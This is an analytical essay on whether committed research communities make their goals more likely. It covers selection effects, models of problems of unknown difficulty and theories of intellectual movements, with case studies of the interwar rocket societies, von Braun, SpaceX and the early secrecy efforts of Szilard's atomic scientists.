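# Whether motivated research communities make their target outcomes more likely

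## What the claim means and how it can be tested

A motivated research community is a group of researchers and supporters who stay together mainly because they want a particular outcome, more than for career, profit or curiosity. The rocket societies of the 1920s wanted spaceflight. Atomic scientists after 1945 wanted nuclear weapons to be controlled, and the families behind research on cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease wanted drugs. Similar communities have formed around law and economics, bioethics, molecular nanotechnology, cryonics, individual schools of psychotherapy and, more recently, the safety of advanced AI.

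It is hard to test whether a research community's strong desire for an outcome makes that outcome more likely, because any given problem comes up only once, either with such a community or without one. A test also needs more precise terms than "success" and "impact".

The target outcome is the state of the world a community set out to bring about, as its members stated it at the time. Later statements can mislead because goals change. A group that set out to cure a disease but ended up running a good patient registry may come to say the registry was its goal all along. A historian who accepts such statements will find that nearly every community succeeded.

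Judging a group by its original goal can, however, give a misleading picture of what it achieved. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) recounts that the sociologist William Gamson counted a movement as successful when it had mainly realised its own goals, and that later scholars dropped or modified that standard. A movement can miss sweeping goals and still win a great deal for the people it represents, or achieve its goal and change almost nothing. Research communities should still be judged first by their original goals, since the claim concerns target outcomes, but by-products should be recorded separately.

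The counterfactual effect is the difference between the chance of the outcome with the community and the chance without it. If a disease has a 30% chance of being cured by 2040 with a community at work and a 10% chance without one, the counterfactual effect is 20 percentage points, whether or not the cure arrives. The definition needs to include a date because the work usually happens later when one group leaves a piece of research undone, as Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who wrote a series of posts on research priorities for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2014, points out. A community may therefore greatly change the chance of a cure by 2040 without changing the chance that one is ever found. If a solution is needed before some other event, such as a war, one that arrives afterward is no better than none.

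### The causal claim and the evidential claim

People often confuse the causal claim that commitment raises the chance of success with the evidential claim that learning of a committed community should raise one's estimate of success. Someone who feels better about a problem after hearing that several thousand capable people have given their careers to it is relying on the evidential claim. That claim does not follow from the causal one, even though news of effort seems like good news if effort helps. An example with invented numbers shows why the inference fails.

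Suppose there are 1,000 problems, half of them easy and half hard. Communities form around 10% of the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones, perhaps because ordinary research solves easy problems before anyone feels the need to organise. A community raises the chance of solving an easy problem from 90% to 95%, and triples the chance of solving a hard one, from 10% to 30%.

| Kind of problem | Number | Chance of solution | Expected solutions |
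|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with a community | 50 | 95% | 47.5 |
| Hard, with a community | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| Easy, no community | 450 | 90% | 405 |
| Hard, no community | 200 | 10% | 20 |

Across all rows, problems with a community end in success 137.5 times out of 350, or 39%, and problems without one end in success 425 times out of 650, or 65%. An observer who knows only that a problem comes from this pool should put its chance of success at 56%, then lower that to 39% on learning that a devoted community has formed around it. The estimate falls because the presence of a community is mostly evidence that the problem is hard. Six in seven of the problems with a community are hard, compared with fewer than a third of the others.

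The causal claim holds throughout. Had the communities never formed, the same 350 problems would have yielded about 75 solutions, or 21%. The communities raised that to 39%, a counterfactual effect of 18 percentage points. Yet the raw comparison makes having a community look 26 points worse than having none. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox: something helps within every group but appears to hurt when the groups are combined. Here it comes from a selection effect, a misleading pattern that arises because communities form around some kinds of problem more than others, or because people remember only some communities.

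The sorting does not have to be very lopsided. If the success rates stay the same and communities still form for 10% of easy problems, then problems with communities have a lower overall success rate than problems without them once communities form for 20% of the hard ones.

The evidential claim does hold for an observer who already knows how hard the problem is. Someone who knows only that a problem is hard should give it a 22% chance, and should raise that to 30% on learning that it has a community. The same goes for a donor deciding whether to found a community, since founding one does not make the problem harder. But outsiders seldom know how hard an unsolved problem is, so for them the existence of a community is also evidence about its difficulty.

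Selection can also make communities look more effective than they are. If the shares are swapped, communities form around 60% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, as might happen if researchers prefer problems that look close to being solved. The success rate is then 86% for problems with a community and 35% for those without, but the communities account for only 7 points of that 51-point gap. Selective recording can have a similar effect. With the original numbers, if historians write up every success but only one failure in ten, communities will have a recorded success rate of 87% when their actual rate was 39%.

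These difficulties also appear in research on political movements, a neighbouring field with enough cases to count. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles from 2001 to 2009 that analysed 54 movements or movement organisations. For 50 of the 54, the analysis found at least one positive influence on politics. The selection of movements limits how far this supports the causal claim, since the civil rights and feminist movements alone made up 22 of the 54. Among the movements in these articles, labour, African American civil rights and feminism had the most newspaper coverage over the twentieth century. For these three, 12.5% of analyses found weak or no influence, while 43% of analyses of the other movements found weak, no or negative influence. Neither figure includes movements too small for sociologists to have studied. Amenta and colleagues accept that the largest movements have changed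 some policies, but consider it an open question how much movements matter in general.

Their review also includes cases where groups mobilised without getting results, or got results with little effort. One study of women's suffrage found no effect in the states where the movement had mobilised, and argued that conditions there helped it gather supporters but not exercise influence. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians gained from affirmative action rules at the US Labor Department, although the organisations representing them had made little effort to get the benefits. White ethnic groups tried to get them and failed. Comparing who lobbied with who won in this case would wrongly suggest that lobbying reduced a group's chances.

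### Effort on a problem of unknown difficulty

The example above used two known levels of difficulty, but the difficulty of real problems isn't given in advance. For some, nobody can estimate the work required even to within a factor of ten. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt gives the examples of building an economical fusion reactor, proving or disproving the Goldbach conjecture, and creating a machine superintelligence. Providing a laptop for every child is also hard, but someone could estimate the cost.

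His model starts from a threshold, D, which he calls the problem's difficulty. Spend less than D and nothing happens; spend D and the whole solution arrives. Since nobody knows D beforehand, the expected chance of success rises smoothly with effort, and everything depends on the shape of that curve. Cotton-Barratt's suggestion is that people who do not know even the order of magnitude should treat every order of magnitude within some plausible range as equally likely. The name for this is a log-uniform distribution. If x is the least effort that could plausibly be enough and y the most, then the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

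log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose a problem might need anywhere from 100 to 10 million researcher-years to solve, with a 20% probability for each of the five factors of ten in that range. A community that puts in the first 1,000 researcher-years has a 20% chance of success, because its work covers the range from 100 to 1,000. If other people were going to spend 100,000 researcher-years anyway, the same community's 1,000 would increase the total by only 1% and raise the chance of success by about 0.09 percentage points. Its effect would be more than 200 times smaller, even with equally able and devoted people.

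The 0.09-point figure is an estimate made before any work began. If 100,000 researcher-years of work have already left the problem unsolved, the lower three-fifths of the range is ruled out, the remaining probability spreads over two factors of ten, and the additional 1,000 researcher-years add about 0.22 points, which is larger but still tiny. In the original range, each doubling of total effort adds 6 points, so a community that arrives late has to match all previous work on the problem to raise the probability by that much.

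On this model the causal claim is nearly always true, and often trivially so, because any added effort within the range the problem might need makes a solution more likely. How much more likely depends on how much work others have done or will do, and motivation matters only through the hours it adds. People overrate their effect when they replace the whole range with a single best guess. Someone convinced that a problem needs 100,500 researcher-years, with 100,000 already spent, will credit the next 1,000 with the entire solution. The same mistake can also cause despair, because with a best guess of a million, the next 1,000 wrongly look worthless.

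The effect can also be measured as time saved. If others supply 10,000 researcher-years every year, an extra 1,000 brings the solution forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, regardless of when it would otherwise have arrived. Five weeks matters a lot for a drug that would save many lives a year. For a problem with a deadline, it matters only if it moves the solution from after the deadline to before it, which will rarely happen.

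How far to trust any of this depends on the assumptions, several of which fail in ways that matter for committed communities.

The threshold is all or nothing, so a treatment that helps without curing does not count as a success. The model also weights every researcher-year equally. Cotton-Barratt admits this is a simplification and doubts that it changes expectations much, but it leaves out the benefit that enthusiasts claim for commitment, that a determined group achieves more in a year than an indifferent one. Finally, the model assumes that the problem has a solution somewhere below y. Building a perpetual motion machine has no solution, and in doubtful cases one has to multiply every figure by the probability that a solution exists.

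The model also fails when people know something about how the problem will be solved. If a task includes a long predictable part, say 1,000 units of routine work, then no amount below 1,000 can succeed, and the probability of success may be concentrated just above it. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 units, the probability is concentrated there instead. Sometimes a solution is clearly far off. Cotton-Barratt's example is sending people to other stars, where present effort may not yet have reached the lowest plausible amount of work needed. In that case, the next thousand researcher-years do almost nothing by themselves for the chance of success, however few people have worked on the problem.

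Finally, he assumes that other people's spending does not respond to one's own. He acknowledges that this could be wrong in either direction, because early work may attract money by showing that an area is worthwhile, or lead others to leave by using up the best opportunities. The assumption is especially doubtful for a motivated research community, which spends much of its effort recruiting. If 1,000 researcher-years of early work lead a government to fund 50,000 more, applying the formula to the 1,000 alone leaves out nearly all of the effect.

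The choice of distribution also needs justification. Cotton-Barratt starts from a Pareto distribution, a related curve on which the next unit of effort has a chance of success proportional to 1/z. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why difficulty should follow that curve, and whether any set of solved problems does. The same question applies to the log-uniform version. Its main support is an argument from ignorance (if we know this little, our curve can't have sharp peaks), so its output is best read as an order of magnitude. For whole fields with many separate problems, Cotton-Barratt argues that returns should follow a logarithmic pattern after the fact, because easy problems are solved first and successes average out. That reasoning fails where one discovery outweighs all the rest, as is usual for a community with a single target outcome.

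Cotton-Barratt's rough estimate of the value of fusion research is relevant to the evidential claim. It assumes spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times what it has spent so far. On these assumptions, each extra dollar has an expected benefit of about $22. People could accept that estimate, devote their lives to fusion, and still expect to die without seeing it. So when many sensible people work on a problem, their effort is evidence that they think the prize is large enough for the odds, but much weaker evidence about the odds themselves.

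### Movements in science, and what their success consists of

Cotton-Barratt's formula takes effort as given. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) draw on the study of social movements to explain where organised effort comes from. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a joint effort to advance a research programme or way of thinking that other scientists or scholars resist. Its core members consciously pursue a more or less coherent programme, which conflicts with what the field regards as normal practice. This makes the movement political, because if it succeeds, positions, attention and money shift to different people. The movement works through organised collective action and lasts for a limited time.

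A motivated research community need not be such a movement. If everyone in the field shares its goal and approves of its methods, there is no resistance to overcome. Nor does a movement have to want anything outside the university. Many communities are both, however, and for those the theory has four propositions:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the central tendencies of their field.
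2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as research funding, jobs, rare equipment or data, and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits: laboratories, conferences, research retreats, university departments.
4. Its success depends on the work members do to present their ideas in ways that chime with the concerns of people in the field.

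Under Proposition 1, communities form where eminent people are unhappy, and under the other three they prosper where there are jobs, money and students. None of the four addresses whether effort will solve the movement's problem. A thriving community may therefore be large because the labour market is good, which is a second reason, besides the sorting by difficulty, to doubt the evidential claim.

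Frickel and Gross define a movement's success as gaining adherents, prestige and some institutional stability. A movement could succeed by this definition, with its own journals, professorships and graduate students, and be no closer to the outcome it originally wanted. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel says it is largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, new ideas are necessary but insufficient, and the ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances. As an example of winning without being right, he cites American climate politics, where deniers organised first and succeeded in blocking policy although the evidence was against them.

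The philosopher Daniel Little argues, in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, that Frickel and Gross's term "general theory" promises too much. He would call their propositions generalisations about conditions that help or hinder movements, with rather little about how those conditions produce their effects in particular episodes. He credits Frickel and Gross with sketching some mechanisms, such as the arrival of newcomers whose experience contradicts the received wisdom, as when women and African American scholars entered urban studies in the 1960s. He also notes that they gave weight to failed movements, which most histories of science don't do.

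Later work tested part of this picture on a much larger scale than case studies allow. *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used computational methods to identify nearly 60,000 new ideas from 1993 to 2016 and followed them through 38 million publications. Whether an idea spread depended on its champions and prominent authors together with its content, including whether people used it consistently, whether it connected with other prominent ideas and whether it fitted existing research traditions. So organisation alone does not explain which ideas spread. The study also measured only diffusion, which does not show that a field reached its goal, since a term can spread through thousands of papers on a disease that nobody has cured.

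### What a case can show

Frickel is as cautious as his critics about the evidence. He told Muehlhauser that the case study method by design "does not produce generalizable knowledge", because it prioritizes the rich detail of a single case. He wanted explicitly comparative research on whether movements arise in the same way in different disciplines and countries, and whether some areas of science produce none. In 2014 he was still looking for a way to identify movements systematically across disciplines and over long periods. Without a systematic list of movements, nobody can say what share of hard problems and what share of easy ones attract a community. Those shares determined the sign of the comparison in the example with 1,000 problems.

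Two practices partly address these problems. The first is to compare several cases. Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies past social movements for lessons about advocacy, treats causal conclusions from any one historical case as quite uncertain and gives much more weight to a pattern that recurs across several movements. This is reasonable, but selection effects recur too. If communities gather around hard problems in every decade, eight cases will be biased in the same direction as one. The second is to choose cases by criteria that a researcher can apply without knowing the outcome. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for past efforts to head off risks using criteria such as the novelty of the predicted event, low concern among leading scientists, and a response that would be of little use if the prediction proved wrong.

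The best test would be a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to the outcome determines where the effort goes. For example, rain on the day of a rally reduces attendance but is unrelated to how the district was already going to vote. *Do Protests Work?*, a review of evidence on protests and voting, excluded two of five leading studies because they were only correlational. There is no comparable natural experiment for research communities, so the assessment has to rely mostly on judgement about particular histories, guided by three questions.

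A research community has achieved its target outcome if the outcome happened as members described it at the time, and by the date they had in mind if they had one. Gaining prestige, funding or a place in the university does not count.

The useful evidence on whether the outcome would have happened anyway comes from outside the community: rivals who were close to the same result without sharing the commitment, governments or firms with their own reasons to pay, and places where the outcome happened without the community. Often the answer is an estimate of how many years sooner the outcome came, with a wide margin of error. It also has to cover the conditions that mattered, because effort rarely produces an outcome alone. In 47 of the 50 instances where Amenta and colleagues found a positive effect of a political movement, the effect depended on something else, such as a favourable political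 alignment.

Testing the claim involves asking what a community's commitment added and what it distorted. Commitment may add work that nobody would have paid for yet, persistence through bad years, or recruits and money from outside. It may also lead members to misread weak results as strong ones, or cause goal displacement, where a sponsor's aim or the group's own survival replaces the original aim. Both can happen in the same community, and then the people who have done most to make the outcome likely are unreliable judges of its probability.

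## The rocket societies and spaceflight

Spaceflight is the case that best supports the claim that commitment makes an outcome more likely. In the early 1920s, the people who wanted humans to travel to other planets had little money or standing. Astronauts first walked on the Moon in 1969, and the engineer whose team designed their rocket had started out in an amateur rocket club in Berlin.

Three men separately worked out the basic ideas of spaceflight. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a deaf Russian schoolteacher, worked on them from the 1890s onward but was almost unknown in the West. Robert Goddard, an American, traced his ambition to an afternoon in 1899 when, as a boy up a cherry tree, he imagined a device that could rise to Mars. Michaud's history of American space advocacy, *Reaching for the High Frontier* (1986), dates his first launch of a liquid-fuelled rocket to March 1926. Hermann Oberth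 gave German enthusiasts their theory. *Breaking the Chains of Gravity* (2015) recounts that examiners rejected his doctoral dissertation on liquid-fuelled rockets in 1922 because it did not meet the requirements for a degree in classical physics. A small press published it the next year. The Smithsonian did fund Goddard's work, but its report on his rockets brought him public ridicule, as Aerospace America's *Goddard and the 1920s space craze* describes.

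Volunteer societies came next. Soviet enthusiasts founded several short-lived ones in the 1920s, largely without state support. Siddiqi (2007), in *Making Spaceflight Modern*, calls them the first societies devoted to space travel. The German Society for Space Travel followed in 1927, the American Interplanetary Society in 1930 and the British Interplanetary Society in 1933. No interwar society had more than 700 members, according to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy, and the German one stopped printing its journal in 1929 for lack of funds.

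Armies provided the large-scale funding. Early in 1932 senior German officers visited the German society's testing ground, watched a rocket fail, and still offered a contract for a demonstration launch. Later that year the army arranged for one of the society's student members, Wernher von Braun, to write a secret dissertation on liquid-fuelled rockets. By age 25 he was supervising 350 employees at Peenemünde, the army's rocket centre, according to *Von Braun* in Physics Today. His team built the V-2, the first ballistic missile. In the Soviet Union, Sergei Korolev likewise persuaded the state to pay for rockets, and a Soviet military missile put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957. Four months later von Braun, by then working for the US Army, launched the first American satellite on another missile.

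### Bainbridge's argument and its critics

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge built a theory on this history in his 1976 book, *The Spaceflight Revolution*. He defended it in *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (2002), which attributes the early development of space technology largely to a social movement whose motives went beyond commerce, war and science.

He sorts the history by how closely people coordinated. In parallel behaviour, people do roughly the same thing for similar reasons without influencing one another, as the three pioneers did. In collective behaviour, people coordinate informally, as they did when the ideas spread in print and enthusiasts found each other. For example, a Soviet newspaper reported Oberth's book within months, and Siddiqi traces how Goddard's name reached Soviet readers through Germany in 1924. The founding of the societies turned this into a social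 movement, with formal organisations. The last form is the institution, here the government space programmes that absorbed the movement.

Bainbridge calls the step between the rocket societies and the space programmes the "military detour". He presents von Braun and Korolev as shrewd entrepreneurs who sold rockets to their governments as weapons because that was what governments would buy. On this account, the enthusiasts were using the army. Frickel and Gross expect to find high-status scholars at the start of a scientific/intellectual movement, but such scholars were mostly absent from this one.

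Two historians give the state a larger role. Michael Neufeld's *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995) stresses the German military's needs, and Walter McDougall's *The Heavens and the Earth* (1985) stresses the Soviet Union's technocratic values. Bainbridge replies that both describe later phases and that the movement was crucial at the very beginning, though he allows that historians can debate how long it remained influential.

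That reply leaves the movement a much smaller role. If the movement mattered only until about 1932, it supplied a few trained people and the conviction that large rockets were possible, and states did the rest. It may also have come first without being necessary, since someone else might have begun a little later. The pioneers' independence supports this possibility, as does Brandau's (2012) finding in *Cultivating the cosmos* that Germans were already discussing spaceflight in popular science and fiction in the late nineteenth century, well before any society existed.

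McDougall's criticism does less damage to Bainbridge's case than it first appears to, however. In a passage that Michaud quotes, McDougall observes that the necessary mathematics, chemistry and metallurgy existed by the 1920s, but that orbital flight cost so much, for such uncertain military or economic benefit, that its origin needs explaining as much as Iberian backing for ocean voyages in the fifteenth century does. Determined advocates are a plausible explanation for why governments paid before the returns were clear.

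In a chapter of Dick and Launius's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Siddiqi traces the standard story of spaceflight to books by enthusiasts, namely von Braun himself and Willy Ley, a veteran of the German rocket clubs. Their version runs from the three pioneers to von Braun's team, and leaves little room for the rocket group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) or for the American Rocket Society. This selection effect in what was recorded distorts which enthusiasts get credit more than it distorts Bainbridge's thesis, because the neglected groups were enthusiasts too. Bainbridge also has a stake, since his 2002 essay ends by calling for a new movement that would archive human personalities in computers and send them to the stars.

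### Whether missiles would have been enough

Spaceflight depended on the rocket societies only if, without them, armies would never have built large rockets, or would have built them but never put anything in orbit.

The V-2's poor value as a weapon supports the idea that armies needed persuading. In an interview with the National WWII Museum, *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld calls it an extraordinarily expensive way to drop a one-ton bomb on a city and says that Germany would have done better to invest in conventional aircraft. One would expect a weapon with so little military value if the people building it wanted something else. But Neufeld also says that the Treaty of Versailles had left the German army small and hampered, and that its officers were looking at exotic technologies as possible future weapons. They went to the testing ground, and armies can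 make bad purchases without being persuaded by visionaries.

A rocket programme staffed by people with no interest in space would settle the matter, but none of the obvious candidates qualifies. The Caltech group began testing rockets in 1936 and soon had US Army funding, and by 1942 it had successfully tested solid and liquid propellants, according to the National Museum of the United States Army's *Early Army Space Innovation*. This military route to rocketry was independent of von Braun, but enthusiasm still played a part, since Michaud describes the founders as a small team of enthusiasts and students. Their early military work was modest, mostly small rockets to help aircraft take off, and they avoided the word "rocket" because of its bad reputation. The American case therefore shows that an army would pay for rocket research in wartime, but not that it would have paid for something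 on the scale of the V-2.

The atomic bomb made long-range missiles well worth having, even if they were too inaccurate and expensive for delivering a ton of ordinary explosive. By the 1950s, two rival states separated by an ocean had nuclear warheads. It's hard to believe that neither would have built long-range missiles by the late 1960s, whatever had happened in Berlin in 1932.

The societies' effect on missiles is therefore best measured by how many years sooner missiles were developed. Neufeld told the National WWII Museum that the V-2 brought forward both the intercontinental missile and the space launch vehicle by "as much as a decade". That is an upper estimate for the whole program the German army paid for. The societies deserve credit for the full decade only if the V-2 would not have been built without them. If the army would have found other engineers and started three years later,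 the societies deserve credit for about three years.

Getting from missiles to satellites was the easier step, because a rocket that can carry a heavy warhead across an ocean can nearly put a lighter load into orbit, as both superpowers soon demonstrated. It is less obvious that anyone would have wanted to launch satellites. Michaud reports that the first American research programmes on launching them, in the 1940s, ended because nobody could find a mission worth the cost. Ten years later, President Eisenhower wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, a mission that required no interest in travelling to other planets. Rosenberg explains in *Far Out* that Eisenhower backed scientific satellites before Sputnik partly to establish that a satellite could pass freely over another country. American cameras were taking pictures from orbit before he left office in January 1961.

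The military case for sending people into space was much weaker. Eisenhower's science advisers played down human spaceflight and preferred automated probes. Meanwhile, enthusiasts had been promoting spaceflight to the public. Von Braun and Ley advised Walt Disney on a series of television programmes about space from 1955, and many of the scholars whom Rosenberg reviews think that such work prepared Americans for the space race. The historian Frank Winter, whose study of the early societies Michaud summarises, considers their greatest contribution to be creating a generation ready to accept spaceflight.

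Yet the decision to go to the Moon came from President Kennedy. In spring 1961, just after the Soviet Union put a man in orbit and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed, he asked his advisers for a race that the United States could win. Michaud finds that lobbying was not the main cause of the decision. The advocates had made the Moon a believable choice by helping to develop the rockets and spreading the idea that the trip was feasible.

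The counterfactual effect depends heavily on the outcome and the date. It may have been large for a satellite by 1960, because a delay of even three or four years would have missed the date, but it was probably close to zero for a satellite by 1980. The effect on a Moon landing by 1970 is the hardest to judge and may well be the largest, since the landing needed advanced rockets, a public that already half believed in the project, and the US-Soviet rivalry at that particular time. All of these estimates should be lower if the German army would have built the V-2 on schedule with other engineers.

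The societies partly succeeded by their own standard. The American society's first listed purpose was to promote interplanetary expeditions and travel. By the mid-1950s, advocates broadly agreed on an order of goals: a launch vehicle, a space station, ships to travel onward from it, a Moon base, and an expedition to Mars followed by a colony. They got the launch vehicle, then some brief visits to the Moon, and then the station.

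### What the military detour cost

More people died building the V-2 than in V-2 attacks. In the National WWII Museum interview, Neufeld estimates that the attacks killed about 5,000 people, while *The Province of All Mankind* gives 2,754. The rocket programme's leaders and Albert Speer's armaments ministry decided to use concentration camp prisoners as labour, and after Allied air raids the regime moved assembly into tunnels near Nordhausen. Up to 25,000 prisoners died in the camp system there, roughly 30% of those who passed through it. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of those deaths to the V-2.

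These deaths belong in any account of what the enthusiasts' commitment achieved. If the societies made rockets arrive several years earlier, they were also a partial cause of a weapon that would otherwise have arrived after the war or not at all, even though they did not intend it.

Von Braun seems to have kept his original aim of spaceflight. He joined the Nazi party in 1937 and became a junior SS officer in 1940, apparently under outside pressure, and Neufeld says that he grew quite loyal to the regime. In March 1944 the Gestapo arrested him, apparently for saying while drunk that Germany would probably lose the war and that the main task was to build a spaceship. He later told the *New Yorker* that he and his colleagues had felt "genuine regret" that their missile had been used to kill, though he had obvious reasons to say so once he was living in America. By the autumn of 1944 his factory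 was producing 600 to 700 missiles a month. This is an odd kind of goal displacement, in which the sponsor's aim replaced the original one in everything the group did while the leader still believed in the original.

The American society drifted away from spaceflight more quietly. It changed its name to the American Rocket Society in 1934 to escape ridicule. By the 1950s it had thousands of members and was increasingly focused on missiles, and some members thought it had lost its adventurous quality. In 1963 it merged into a professional institute for aerospace engineers. Michaud reports, citing the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, that a smaller group, which included von Braun and Ley and modelled itself on the old German society, stopped existing after Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon. Its members thought the job was done, though nobody had yet gone beyond Earth orbit.

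Even the Apollo program changed the enthusiasts' plan to suit its sponsor. They had wanted to build a space station first and depart for the Moon from there, which would have left a permanent base in orbit. NASA chose a quicker method, in which a landing craft separated from its parent ship near the Moon and later rejoined it. This helped win the race to the Moon but left nothing in Earth orbit to build on. Michaud suggests that the race may have sped up the first journey to another world but delayed a lasting human presence in space.

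The British society kept its original aim. In 1947 Arthur Cleaver, one of its leading engineers, urged members to resist the military use of rockets at every opportunity. But the society built no rockets, because British law forbade private tests of liquid-fuelled ones and members had no money for hardware. They wrote papers and designed spaceships instead.

### The second wave of space advocates

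After Apollo, Americans founded a new set of pro-space groups. By 1984 there were about 48, with total memberships above 300,000 and combined budgets above $30 million. The most ambitious was the L-5 Society, which grew out of the physicist Gerard O'Neill's proposal for colonies in space and wanted an independent society there. If numbers and enthusiasm had determined what the rocket societies of the 1930s achieved, these later groups should have achieved far more.

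In the book's *Conclusion* (1986), Michaud finds that the groups had mostly not made a difference and had played no significant part in most major decisions on space policy since 1972. Supporters of satellites that would beam solar power to Earth won no funding from Congress, and the Planetary Society failed to get a mission to Halley's comet. President Reagan approved a space station mainly because NASA and the aerospace industry had lobbied for it and he liked the idea.

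The groups' one clear victory was the defeat of the Moon treaty, which the L-5 Society opposed because the society valued the lack of legal restrictions in space. But the groups had stronger allies, whose real concern was the law of the sea, and were asking the government to refuse something, which costs taxpayers nothing. Michaud had himself written in favour of space colonies, so he had no motive to understate what their supporters had won.

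He does credit the groups with slower effects, such as making unusual ideas respectable and training activists who later held influential positions. Some of those activists helped win official backing for private launch vehicles. These effects are plausible, but almost any movement can claim them.

Polling gives little support to the idea that the public was gradually converted. In the General Social Survey, which questions a random sample of Americans, 7.8% wanted more spending on space in 1973 and 10.8% did in 1998. Bainbridge extends those figures in a straight line to a majority in about 2325, though not as a serious forecast. The peak was 18.9% in 1988, when the Space Shuttle returned to flight after the *Challenger* disaster. The share who wanted cuts fell more, from 61.4% in 1973 to 42.2% in 1998, but the whole decline came by 1983. The new groups were multiplying in that decade, though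 the government had also already cut the space budget, and people may want fewer cuts after some have been made.

The L-5 Society's aim became less clear, though no army was responsible. Keith Henson wrote in its newsletter in 1985 that a general enthusiasm for space was gradually replacing the goal of living there, and that the society had lost a clear goal in the process.

The two waves differed more in their position than in their commitment. Around 1930, a few hundred amateurs were doing a large part of the world's work on liquid-fuelled rockets, and they could offer a skill that governments lacked and might want. The later groups were asking a government with its own engineers to spend more, and the space programme had employed over 400,000 people at its peak in 1965. This pattern roughly fits Cotton-Barratt's model, in which effort matters most when few other people are contributing.

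### SpaceX

In 1976 Bainbridge forecast that space technology would advance gradually for 20 to 50 years, with a real possibility of a second revolution, or at least very rapid ordinary progress, soon after the turn of the century. This forecast was broad enough to fit many outcomes. By 2002 he was more pessimistic. NASA had cancelled the X-33, a prototype for a cheaper launch vehicle, and he concluded that low-cost launch was still a long way off. He also doubted that better rockets would be enough without a strong new motive to use them, since he saw no economic reason for people to go beyond the Moon.

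That same year Elon Musk founded SpaceX with the stated aim of settling Mars. He came to it partly through the movement, and the year before he had given money to the Mars Society, a group of enthusiasts for Martian settlement. SpaceX learned to land its rockets and fly them again, and in 2025 it made more than 150 orbital launches, about half the world's total. At a list price of around $70 million, its Falcon 9 carries cargo to low orbit for roughly $4,000 a kilogram. The Space Shuttle cost more than $50,000 a kilogram, if the whole programme's cost is spread over its flights. The Falcon 9 figure is a price and the Shuttle figure is a cost, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain.

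Bainbridge was therefore wrong about the technology, but the way he was wrong somewhat supports his theory. There were few launches to sell in 2002, so a company that only wanted to serve existing customers had little reason to pursue reuse. But a founder who wanted to move large numbers of people to Mars needed cheap launches whether or not there was a market for them.

SpaceX still depended on ordinary demand for its revenue. NASA gave it a large contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station in 2008, when the company had nearly run out of money. Most of its launches now carry satellites for Starlink, its own internet service, whose customers don't need to care about Mars. Enthusiasm was also common among companies that did much less. Space advocates were founding private launch firms in the early 1980s. Jeff Bezos started Blue Origin in 2000 with a vision of millions of people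 living in space, but it didn't reach orbit until 2025. Crediting SpaceX's success to its mission repeats the error of counting only the successes.

SpaceX has not yet achieved its target outcome of landing people on Mars. It has built a large commercial business along the way, much as von Braun's team built a missile. The business has been far more benign than the missile, but it raises the same practical difficulty. Starlink's customers pay for internet access, and whether the profits fund travel to Mars depends on the people who control the company continuing to want that.

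## Atomic scientists and the control of nuclear weapons

Unlike the rocket enthusiasts, who wanted to make something happen, the atomic scientists who gathered around the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wanted to prevent a German monopoly on nuclear weapons and, later, an arms race and nuclear war. It is harder to credit anyone with preventing a disaster, because it might not have happened even without their efforts. Between 1939 and 1972, members of this community tried keeping discoveries secret, building the bomb before Germany did, lobbying over its use and control, and meeting Soviet colleagues in private.

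In London in 1933, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hitting an atomic nucleus releases more neutrons, which hit other nuclei. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), recounts that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, suspected Szilard of wanting money from the patent, and found scientific secrecy alien.

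Their doubts were reasonable. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out that in 1934 nobody knew of a nuclear process that would do what the patent required. Szilard planned to start his search with iridium, which is fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table. Grace interviewed Wellerstein for a case study of Szilard published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions, including that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. The early warning was useful mainly to Szilard himself, because five years of thinking about chain reactions had prepared him better than anyone to recognise the right process when it was discovered.

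### The secrecy campaign of 1939–40

In January 1939 physicists in America learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would follow. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

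Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was studying fission, saying he might cable later about withholding results. Two days later, Fermi sent Joliot a letter about his fission experiments that didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's group published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

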